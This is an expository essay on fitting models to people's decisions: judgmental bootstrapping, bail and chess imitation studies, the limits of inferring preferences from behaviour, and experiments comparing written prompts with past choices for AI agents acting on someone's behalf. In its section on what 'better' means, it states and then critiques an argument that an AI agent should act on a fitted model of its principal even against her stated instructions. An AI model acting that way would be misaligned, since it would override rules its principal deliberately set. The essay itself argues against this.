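Because r̄ is at most 1, the denominator is at most M, so the sum predicts at least as well as the average cue. If two cues each correlate .40 with the outcome and .50 with each other, their sum correlates .46 with the outcome. The same reasoning applies when the outputs of many random models replace the cues. The average of those outputs gives every cue the same weight, so it is the equal-weights model, and it must predict better than the typical random model.

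Equal weights can even predict better than a regression fitted to the outcomes, because the regression must estimate its weights from limited data. Dawes says a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue. The Illinois data had 90 students and ten cues, or nine cases per cue, and equal weights predicted better. Goldberg's data had 78 cases per cue, and the regression predicted much better.

According to Dawes, the judge contributes the choice of cues and the direction in which each one points. He and Corrigan concluded in 1974 that people need to pick the right variables "and then know how to add". Einhorn's study of doctors judging Hodgkin's disease supports this. The doctors rated severity and coded features of 193 patients' biopsies. Their severity ratings had practically no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the coded features did predict it. Copying the doctors' own weights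 would not have helped, since *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* records a difference of −.01 between the doctors and the models fitted to their ratings.

Dawes also describes a case in which people used equal weights because they could not agree on any others. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. The policymakers told Hammond and Adelman that three effects of a bullet mattered: how well it stopped an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each effect, without deciding how much each should count. With the three ratings weighted equally, the top-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

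Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlations are the wrong test, because they ignore that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best from a set, such as the strongest applicants for a fixed number of places, and that a correlation reflects how well a method ranks them. That is a good answer for admissions, but the shop owner decides each refund request separately. A formula can rank her customers almost as she would and still decide some requests differently.

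The fitted model gives a receipt twice as much weight as an early return or a regular customer. An equal-weights formula would give one point for each, and its scores on her eight invented requests would correlate with the model's at .94. But three requests would tie at one point: a stranger with a receipt on day 40, a stranger without one on day 10, and a regular without one on day 40. The model pays the first and refuses the other two. The formula has to treat all three the same, so it will depart from the policy the model captured wherever the agent sets the threshold.

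The weights on the cues matter much less for predicting an outcome than for deciding as the owner would. So when a fitted model predicts outcomes better than a judge, that is poor evidence that it has captured the judge's policy, because a formula without the judge's priorities might have predicted just as well. To show that its model represents the owner in particular, an agent would have to test it against her decisions, alongside a formula that uses only whether each cue counts for or against a refund.

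### Bail judges and chess players

Later researchers repeated the comparison with more data and more flexible models. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges must predict what defendants would do if released. Their main algorithm learned from what released defendants had actually done. In one simulation, its recommendations reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

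Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm that, unlike the first, was a model of the judges. It predicted whether a judge would release a given defendant, and releasing defendants according to its predictions gave better results than the judges' real decisions. The researchers concluded that whatever makes judges depart from their predicted decisions, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly adds noise. This method is judgmental bootstrapping with a modern algorithm in place of the regression.

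The bail data are harder to interpret than Goldberg's. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate it, partly by relying on the more or less random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Judges may also care about things that the algorithm does not predict. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied a more cautious definition of error to the same data. It counts a decision as a prediction mistake only if the decision is inconsistent with accurate predictions even after allowing for judges' own aims and for information that researchers lack. Under that definition, a judge who jails more people than the algorithm would is not necessarily making a mistake.

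A model of one person can average out only that person's inconsistency, but a model of many judges also averages out the differences between them, much as the mean of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did. Research on imitation in chess shows both effects. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on written records of online games by players below a set rating. The networks learned only to predict how each record continued, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. Whether the rating limit was 1000 or 1300, the networks played at about 1500.

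They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, it makes each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near 0, it almost always makes the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of the teachers' scores. Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. If weak players usually find the right move and blunder in different ways, the right move gets the most votes.

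Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Its data was less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated one, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They add that their results show only that the networks remove errors, and give no evidence that they can find solutions that human experts could not.

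The choice of temperature matters for an agent that predicts its principal's next decision. Suppose the shop owner grants 60% of similar requests from regulars without receipts, and refuses the rest when she is tired. An agent that samples from a perfect model of her will also refuse 40%, but at random. An agent that always gives her most likely answer will grant them all, but it will also exaggerate her bias. If she refuses 60% of otherwise similar requests from the group she treats harshly, this agent will refuse them all.

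*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls the removal of errors "skill denoising" and adds two other ways an imitator can outperform its sources. In skill selection, the model learns from several specialists who each tend to produce data within their own expertise. In skill generalization, it learns to combine what different experts know, provided the training data are varied enough and include examples of such combinations. These results come from controlled experiments, so it is unclear how well they apply to ordinary records of people's work.

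A company whose refund log comes from several clerks might benefit from skill selection. If one clerk handles electronics and another clothing, a model could learn from each in their own department and do better overall than either. A model trained on one owner's decisions can improve on her mostly through denoising, which requires her errors to be uncorrelated. But her Friday errors are all refusals. If most of the requests in the log had come in on Friday evenings, the model's most likely answer would be the one she gives when she is tired.

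## What "better" means when the decision is the principal's own

The research on judges suggests an argument for letting an AI agent act on a fitted model of its principal:

1. A model of a judge is more accurate than the judge.
2. A principal deciding their own affairs is a judge of what they want.
3. An aligned agent, meaning one that serves its principal's wishes, does whatever is most accurate.

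It follows that the agent should act on the model, even when the principal has said something else. Published comparisons support the first premise on average, though the gain is small and nearly disappears for experts. The bigger problem is that "accurate" is clear in the first premise but could mean several things in the third.

### What the judges were scored against

In two tasks from *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, researchers compared polygraph examiners' verdicts with actual thefts and analysts' forecasts with actual returns. In both cases, someone could find out that the expert was wrong without asking the expert. The evidence for models is weak where the standard was itself a person's opinion.

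The shop owner has to guess whether a claim is fraudulent and whether a disappointed customer will stay away, and a formula might predict both better than she does. But she also has to decide how much a loyal customer's goodwill is worth to her, and no record of outcomes could show that she got that wrong.

People do misjudge what they want, as when they regret a purchase, so the second premise isn't simply false. But it needs a criterion, and the lens model equation shows how much depends on the choice. If the criterion is the owner's own score for the request in front of her, her judgments and the criterion are the same numbers, so G and C both equal 1 and R_e equals R_s. The model can't outperform her on this criterion, because her achievement is R_s² + (1 − R_s²) = 1 and the model's is R_s, which is .82 for her refund scores.

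If the criterion is instead her average score for each request over the two days, the model does better. Its predictions correlate with those averages at .93, while her individual scores correlate with them at .88. Both figures are inflated, because the averages and the model are based on the same 16 scores. The owner, the model and the requests are the same in both comparisons.

### Four targets

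An agent could try to be accurate about at least four things:

- the principal's next choice, which is what she would do if the request reached her now
- the choice she would repeat, which is what she would usually decide if the same request came in on many different days
- the choice she would endorse on reflection, with time to think and her other decisions in view
- the policy she has stated

These can all differ. Suppose the owner announced an end to exceptions for regulars because she can never refuse someone she knows, but she still gives in whenever she is at the counter.

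| Request | Next choice | Choice she would repeat | Choice on reflection | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a receipt, day 20, Friday evening | refuse | pay | pay | pay |
| Regular without a receipt, day 10, Friday evening, before the announcement | refuse | pay | pay | refuse |
| Customer from the group she treats harshly, with a receipt, day 10 | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
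| Stranger with a receipt, day 35, for a kettle that broke on day 34 | refuse | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Regular without a receipt, day 10, Tuesday, after the announcement | pay | pay | refuse | refuse |

Any two columns differ in at least two rows, so an agent that is perfectly accurate about one target will make mistakes about each of the others. The agent can't use the third premise as guidance until somebody picks a column.

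The easiest way to score an agent is by how well it predicts its principal's next choice. Ellis and Huang score each agent by the share of a person's later lottery choices it predicts. But six of the 13 lottery questions in each round test for well-known departures from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. An agent can therefore raise its score by reproducing inconsistent choices that the person might reject on reflection.

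The natural way to test whether a person would repeat a choice is to ask them twice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults the same survey questions two weeks apart, and people agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A language model given a two-hour interview with each person and their other survey answers matched 72.8% of the first answers.

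Such a model can exceed 79.5%. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 88% of the time and no otherwise. Two of her answers will agree about 79% of the time, but a model that always answers yes will match her 88% of the time. So a model can give a person's usual answer more reliably than the person does, and to that extent the argument from judges carries over to personal choices.

Whether an agent should give its principal's usual answer depends on why the principal's answers vary. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people were asked the same question several times in a row and knew it was the same question. 71% still gave different answers, so forgetting can't explain the variation, and some of it may be deliberate. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested several explanations for why people mix their choices and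 found that random variation explained most of the mixing and a genuine preference for mixing explained little.

Reflection is harder to observe. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people whether they wanted their choices between lotteries to obey six basic rules. One was transitivity, meaning that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Accepting a rule meant that it would determine a choice for them, with real money at stake. People accepted the rules about 85% of the time and their deliberately unappealing opposites about 10% of the time. They then broke the rules they had accepted about as often as people who had rejected those rules.

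When the experimenters pointed out a conflict, people changed their lottery choices in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases they left the conflict unresolved. People sided with the rule more than three times as often as with their choices, which counts against fitting a model to the raw choices. However, these were abstract rules of logic, and a shopkeeper may be less attached to a rule like "only with a receipt". The unresolved cases also show that reflection does not always produce an answer.

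In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell students reconsider inconsistent choices about hypothetical retirement investments. The revised choices obeyed almost all the rules better. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the main methods in this research as involving some "education" or "preaching", so what people endorse may depend partly on how the experimenter puts the question.

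### Noise, bias and deliberate exceptions

The owner's departures from her rule differ in how often they recur and in whether she would defend them. Her refusals when she is tired are noise, and her harshness towards one group is bias. Until the announcement, her refunds to regulars were a deliberate exception, because they recurred like the bias but she would have defended them.

Averaging removes noise only when the errors cancel out, and her errors all push her towards refusing. Her scores for the eight invented requests average 7 on Tuesday, when she is rested, and 5 on Friday. The model's scores average 6, so it is a point stricter than she is when rested. It also refuses three of the eight requests, more than she refuses on either Tuesday (one) or Friday (two).

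Fitting a model to the owner's past decisions averages over them, which preserves frequent patterns. These include her biases, as well as her deliberate exceptions if they are common and the model has a variable for them. But frequency is a poor guide to which decisions she stands by. Suppose she once gave a refund on day 60 to a man whose wife had just died. She might defend that decision more firmly than any other, but it is one among hundreds, so the regression leaves it in the residual along with her slips.

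### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wishes from errors

An agent can't separate its owner's errors from the owner's wishes just by watching the owner, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what the person does in each situation. They assume the observer already knows this policy perfectly, so more data can't help.

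Suppose the owner pays a certain kind of request on Tuesdays and refuses it on Fridays. Two situations with two possible actions allow four sets of wishes, and each has a planner that produces exactly what she does:

| What she wants | How well she pursues it | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay on both days | well on Tuesday, badly on Friday | pays | refuses |
| To refuse on both days | badly on Tuesday, well on Friday | pays | refuses |
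| To pay on Tuesday and refuse on Friday | well on both days | pays | refuses |
| To refuse on Tuesday and pay on Friday | badly on both days | pays | refuses |

An agent trying to help her should pay on Friday if the first or last row is true, and refuse if either of the other two is. The one-line proof of the general theorem uses, for any policy and reward function, the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy.

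When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that this preference favours the wrong ones. Once a program contains the owner's policy, it needs very little extra code to say that she wants nothing, or that she wants whatever she does. A realistic account needs more code because it has to specify how much tiredness affects her and when. Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't help to distinguish an account from its mirror image, in which both the wishes and the planner are reversed. The first two rows of the table mirror each other, and so do the last two.

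The theorem is proved, but the claim that realistic accounts are longer is less secure, since Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it informally and label it a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could design one in which the true account is short.

Even perfectly rational behaviour fits more than one reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the assumptions that economists and machine-learning researchers have each added to deal with this problem. Economists who fit dynamic discrete choice models assume that choices look random because the person sees something the observer doesn't. On that assumption, the owner's Friday refusals are good decisions with hidden reasons. Goldberg treated similar variation in his psychologists' judgments mainly as unreliability.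 A log of decisions can't show which view is right.

An agent can still predict what the owner will choose next, or what she usually chooses, without a theory of her wishes. The theorem matters when an agent tries to correct her, because the agent then needs to know which of her choices are errors.

### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. They infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The most common such assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones.

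*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how assuming noisy rationality can mislead. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say she underestimated the work, but an observer who allows only for random error can't tell her from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

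So Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the person is close to optimal or the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. In simulations, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network approximated the planner so imprecisely that an exact model of rationality, even a slightly wrong one, did better overall.

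Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples in which the goals are known. With enough data, this works as well as any method could, even if the behaviour is very poor, provided that later behaviour is of the same kind as the examples. Such examples are easy to get when the goal is to move a robot arm to a marked spot, but to get them for the owner's feelings about her regulars, someone would already have to know those feelings.

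A known bias can help reveal what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a walker can reach either of two rewards only by passing a hole. A rational walker stays away whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) similarly gives conditions under which yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty reveal a person's exact preferences, even if the person decides imperfectly.

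All these replies depend on a roughly correct model of how wishes relate to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of this relationship will ever be free of error. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, where actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals.

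An agent could also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confident manner means he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both of these opposite wishes, but the steps in her reasoning would show which one she has, and someone could read those steps if Alice were a program.

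The owner can tell the agent, "Ignore what I decide on Friday evenings." If the agent believes her, it learns that those decisions are a poor guide to what she values, which no number of log entries could establish. Believing her is also a normative assumption, and not always a safe one, because people's accounts of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. But she can inspect and correct that assumption, unlike a planner hidden inside a fitted model.

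### When choices conflict with considered wishes

Suppose a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to argue that the operators of an online platform can harm users even if they only want to please them, because they infer users' wishes from their behaviour.

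They model a user as two selves. The considered self decides whether to visit the platform, and gets a value v from each item for as long as it is interested. After each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of the time. The impulsive self moves straight on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the considered self has had enough. The expected number of items in a visit, and the visit's expected worth to the considered self, are

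items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

worth = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = .8, the considered self wants five items on average and gains 5 from them. If p is .8, the impulsive self adds four more items, each of which reduces that gain by 1, so the user sees nine items and the visit is worth 1. If the material were better and had no impulsive pull (p = 0 and q = 8/9), the user would also see nine items, but the visit would be worth 9. The platform sees the same average length in both cases.

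Visits get longer as the platform raises p, up to p = 5/6, where the user sees ten items and gains nothing. Above that value, the considered self stops visiting, and the platform loses its most engaged user without warning.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue from a mathematical model, without data on real users. They make the normative assumption that the considered self's preferences are the person's actual ones. That seems right for the crisps, but a person's considered plans can also be joyless or borrowed from someone else, and the model can't represent that. The model doesn't imply that every impulse is harmful, since what tempts the impulsive self may also please the considered one.

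The paper suggests using evidence from outside the visit itself to tell the cases apart. A platform could ask people how they feel afterwards, or how long they had meant to stay. It could also insert a pause and see whether they leave, or count how many users choose to switch on such pauses. An agent with a model of its principal could use similar evidence. If the owner says on Saturday that she regrets Friday's refusals, her regret is evidence about her wishes that Friday's decisions don't provide.

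### Rules that people adopt to restrain themselves

Some stated rules exist because the person expects to choose badly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the later benefit is worth 30. The person values anything t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its full amount, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting that fits human behaviour fairly well. Before the person buys, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats staying at home. Once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

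Skalse and Abate note that the best policy for this person now depends on when one asks. They also prove that behaviour alone generally can't identify the right policy for people who discount in this way. A model fitted to months of such behaviour would correctly predict that the person will skip the next session, and an agent acting on that prediction would cancel the booking.

People who foresee their own lapses often plan around them. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent that knows it will give in to a small nearby reward takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid passing it. The detour looks like a mistake to an observer who doesn't know about the temptation. A rule that a person sets to restrain themselves can look just as mistaken to someone reading a log of their behavior, because it forbids what they keep choosing.

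The owner's announcement about regulars is a rule of this kind, and a model fitted to her log doesn't account for it. The more often she gave in before the announcement, the more confidently the model will predict that she would give in again, so acting on its predictions would override the rule most in the cases where she most needed it.

Still, the agent need not enforce every such rule for ever. If the owner makes an exception the following month, she may have lapsed or changed her mind, and her behaviour looks the same either way. The agent can ask her, preferably when no regular customer is at the counter.

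## Whether people convey their wishes better by stating or by choosing

An agent can ask its principal what she wants, which relies on her knowing the answer and being able to put it into words, or it can read her log and rely on her choices to show it. Psychologists were comparing these two sources long before people delegated tasks to software. They asked people how much weight they gave each cue when making a judgment, fitted a model to the same people's actual judgments, and compared the stated weights with the fitted ones. They call the agreement between the two self-insight.

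### What people say about their own weights

The formula fitted to the shop owner's scores gives a receipt 50% of the total weight, a month's delay 25% and being a regular 25%. Suppose she says the weights are 70%, 20% and 10%. Under the fitted weights, a stranger with a receipt on day 40 and a regular without one on day 10 have equally strong claims. Under her stated weights, the stranger's claim is stronger, at 70 to 30.

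In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) tested how well people can report what their choice of a school depends on. Participants chose 14 times among three invented high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate, then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from .34 to .54 across four studies. The two sets of weights implied different choices 16% to 21% of the time. Parents of teenagers knew their own weights no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents did.

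Fourteen choices can't reveal anyone's weights exactly, so Cash and Oppenheimer also simulated people who applied their stated weights perfectly. The correlation between these simulated people's stated and fitted weights was about .79, which is a fairer ceiling than 1. Real people sometimes choose inconsistently, so some of their shortfall from that ceiling may come from this and not from poor self-knowledge. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out more generally that the stated policy and the fitted policy are separate measurements, and either may be wrong when they disagree.

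Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, blame some of the older studies' poor results on the assumption that everyone adds up weighted attributes, as a regression does. They had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and fitted several models to each person's choices. The weighted sum best described only 40% of people. The others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. With a suitable model for each person, stated and fitted weights correlated at .80 and .86 for homes and .57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the home task had predicted .44.

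The people in this experiment also knew their own weights better than outsiders could infer them. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for guessing the weights accurately. The strangers' correlations were lower than the participants' own by .17 for homes and .25 for films.

These results look much better than those for school choice, but the two teams calculated different correlations. Morris and colleagues compared the weights across nine attributes for one person at a time. Someone who reports caring more about a film's plot than its cinematography can score well on this measure just by being like most people. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time. Their measure shows whether a parent who claims to care more than other parents about graduation rates really does, which is harder to report accurately. Morris and colleagues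 also told participants beforehand to notice how they were choosing, whereas a shop owner gets no such warning before she forms her habits.

Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people are better at recognising their own policy than at stating it. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. If people can recognise their own policies, an agent could show its principal a fitted policy and ask whether it looks like hers.

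### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang directly tested whether an AI agent learns more from a person's words or from their choices. They recruited American adults online in early 2026. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. Participants could see their earlier choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. They then made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI. They had good reason to take the tasks seriously, because their bonus came from a lottery that either they or one of their agents had chosen.

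Ellis and Huang dropped 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions said nothing useful, which left 267. For each of them, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from different kinds of information:

| Information given to the predictor | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
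| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so the language model had no advantage over it.

The 65% in the first row comes from knowing how people in general choose. Over that baseline, the prompt adds six percentage points and the choices add nine. An agent given two of the person's hard choices, or two of those that test for departures from expected utility, did about as well as one given the prompt. Easy choices helped less because one lottery in each pair was clearly better, so nearly everybody chose it and the answer revealed little about the individual. The owner's decision to refund a broken kettle returned with a receipt reveals little for the same reason.

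Words seem able to convey what a person's choices reveal. When Claude read a person's 13 choices and described them in a prompt, an agent with that description did about as well as one with the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often. But when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its prompts scored only 71%, no better than people's own. GPT-5.4 scored 74% when it worked from Claude's prompts, so the weakness was in the prompts it had written.

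Results varied widely between people. The choice-based agent did better for 46% of them, the prompt-based agent did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The choice-based agent's advantage was largest for people who often showed the patterns associated with the economist Maurice Allais. For example, someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, which should not change the preference under expected utility theory. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none of these patterns. With each additional pattern, the prompt-based agent's score fell by 4.1 points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more of these patterns have preferences with more parts to describe, and that choices combine the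 parts without anyone having to list them.

People were poor judges of which method suited them. Before making their new choices, they had to delegate to either an agent that used their prompt or one that used their past choices. Among those for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably different from chance. Carelessness does not explain this, because 82% delegated to the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who chose the prompt-based agent expected it to do better, but on average it did worse.

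Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both a person's prompt and that person's choices, and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang connect this difference with training, since Anthropic's methods put more emphasis on stated goals, but this is a guess because the two models differ in many other ways.

Following the prompt in such cases reduces accuracy somewhat. Claude's prompt-based and choice-based predictions differed on a quarter of the questions, and because there were only two lotteries to choose from, one prediction had to be right each time. The choice-based predictions were three points more accurate overall, so they were right in about 14 of every 25 conflicts and the prompt-based ones in 11. Claude leaned towards the prompt, the slightly less accurate source. Match rates can't settle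 whether it should do so anyway because the prompt is an instruction, since that is a question about authority.

### What matching the next choice shows

The experiment shows which source better predicts people's choices a few minutes later in the same kind of problem, not whether they would stand by those choices. Some of the choice-based agent's lead may come from reproducing people's inconsistencies on the six questions designed to reveal them.

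That is only part of the explanation. The choice-based agent led by four points on those questions, but also by four on the easy ones and three on the hard ones. On the easy questions it matched people's choices 99% of the time, against 95% for the prompt-based agent. Where the prompt-based agent differed from their choices, people seem unlikely, on reflection, to side with it and take a plainly worse lottery, so they had probably worded their instructions badly.

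Lotteries also suit learning from choices unusually well, because everything relevant is on the screen and the new questions closely resemble the old ones. An agent can't learn from a traveller's past bookings that she will be recovering from surgery next month, but she can mention it in one sentence. The owner's announcement about regulars is another fact of this kind. People in the lottery experiment had no such news to report, so the experiment hardly tested the main strength of stating wishes in words, which is conveying facts like these.

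### Writing instructions when the goal is clear

People may write a poor prompt because they don't know what they want or because they don't know how to instruct an agent. Imas, Lee and Misra removed the first problem in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by giving everyone the same goal. Each participant wrote two prompts for AI agents haggling over a used Toyota, one for buying and one for selling, and could test them as often as they liked. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so the two had $4,000 to divide if they made a deal and gained nothing if they didn't. Participants earned more if their agents won a larger share.

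Imas and colleagues found that results varied at least as much when agents bargained for people as when people bargained with each other directly. If the agents were simply objective, everyone should have got similar results, apart from the randomness of the language model. The agents had no information about the people who instructed them, yet those people's characteristics, including personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation in results. A numerical representation of the prompts' wording explained 63%. Using better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

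Prompts depend on how well people write as well as how well they know themselves. Two shop owners could want exactly the same refund policy and end up with different ones because one writes better instructions. A fitted model doesn't require its principal to write instructions, and this is an advantage whether or not she shows better judgment in her choices than in her statements.

An agent can also help its principal state their wishes by asking questions. In *Eliciting human preferences with language models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model question people, including about borderline cases they might not have considered. The answers were often more informative than prompts people wrote unaided. Working systems have since used similar interviews. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and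 how they wanted an agent to negotiate. Agents then made deals for them, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

A good interviewer would skip the broken kettle and ask the shop owner about a regular customer with no receipt on day 40. Her answer would be a statement, but the agent could learn as much from it as from a well-chosen entry in her log.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) let people compare both kinds of model for deciding which charity should get each delivery of donated food. Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers fitted a model to each participant's choices. Participants also wrote explicit scoring rules, then compared the two models and decided which represented them better. This comparison shows which model a person endorses, though the lottery experiment suggests that it may not be the one that predicts them best.

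### How closely digital twins resemble individuals

Ellis and Huang's agent learned people's preferences about lotteries from their responses to lotteries. A more ambitious kind of fitted model, called a digital twin, is meant to answer almost any question as a particular person would. Researchers usually build one by giving a language model a long record of the person's answers.

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset in which some 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that digital twins of these respondents predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the human benchmark. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), researchers calculate such percentages by asking people the same questions twice and dividing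 the twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. A score of 100% would mean that the twin reproduces a person's answers as accurately as the person does.

A model can score well by giving the most common answer, so the twin's 88% is not the share of a person that it has captured. If 90% of shopkeepers would refund a kettle that broke on day three, with a receipt, a model that answers "refund" for every shopkeeper would be right 90% of the time with no information about any of them.

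Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore compared twins with simpler predictors. They invited Twin-2K-500 participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and put the same questions to their twins. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, so it measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another.

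| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | .629 | .001 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .080 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | .748 | .197 |

The long record hardly improved accuracy compared with 14 facts such as age, income and political party. It raised the correlation, but only to a modest level. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the long record might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but those built from the long record put the two people in the right order.

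Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compare language models with a still simpler method, which predicts that everyone will give the average human answer to the question. It beat the language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales of 0 to 100. The method needs other people's answers to the same question, which an agent may not have, but the result shows how high a predictor can score without using any information about the individual.

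Ahn and colleagues examined what the twins missed by subtracting the average answer to each question from each person's answer. People had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate stable differences from noise. In Twin-2K-500, 61.2% of the variance in these deviations was stable. The twins' predictions explained 5.28% of the variance, or about 9% of the stable portion. Most of what they missed was therefore lasting differences between people, which a better predictor could in principle have caught.

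Most of that lasting difference is specific to particular questions. The owner may be more generous than other shopkeepers overall, and a general description of her could convey that. She may also be lenient about missing receipts and strict about late returns. In Twin-2K-500, overall tendencies made up 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points, and question-specific differences made up the other 54.8. The twins recovered about a third of the overall tendencies but only a tenth of the question-specific differences. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific differences.

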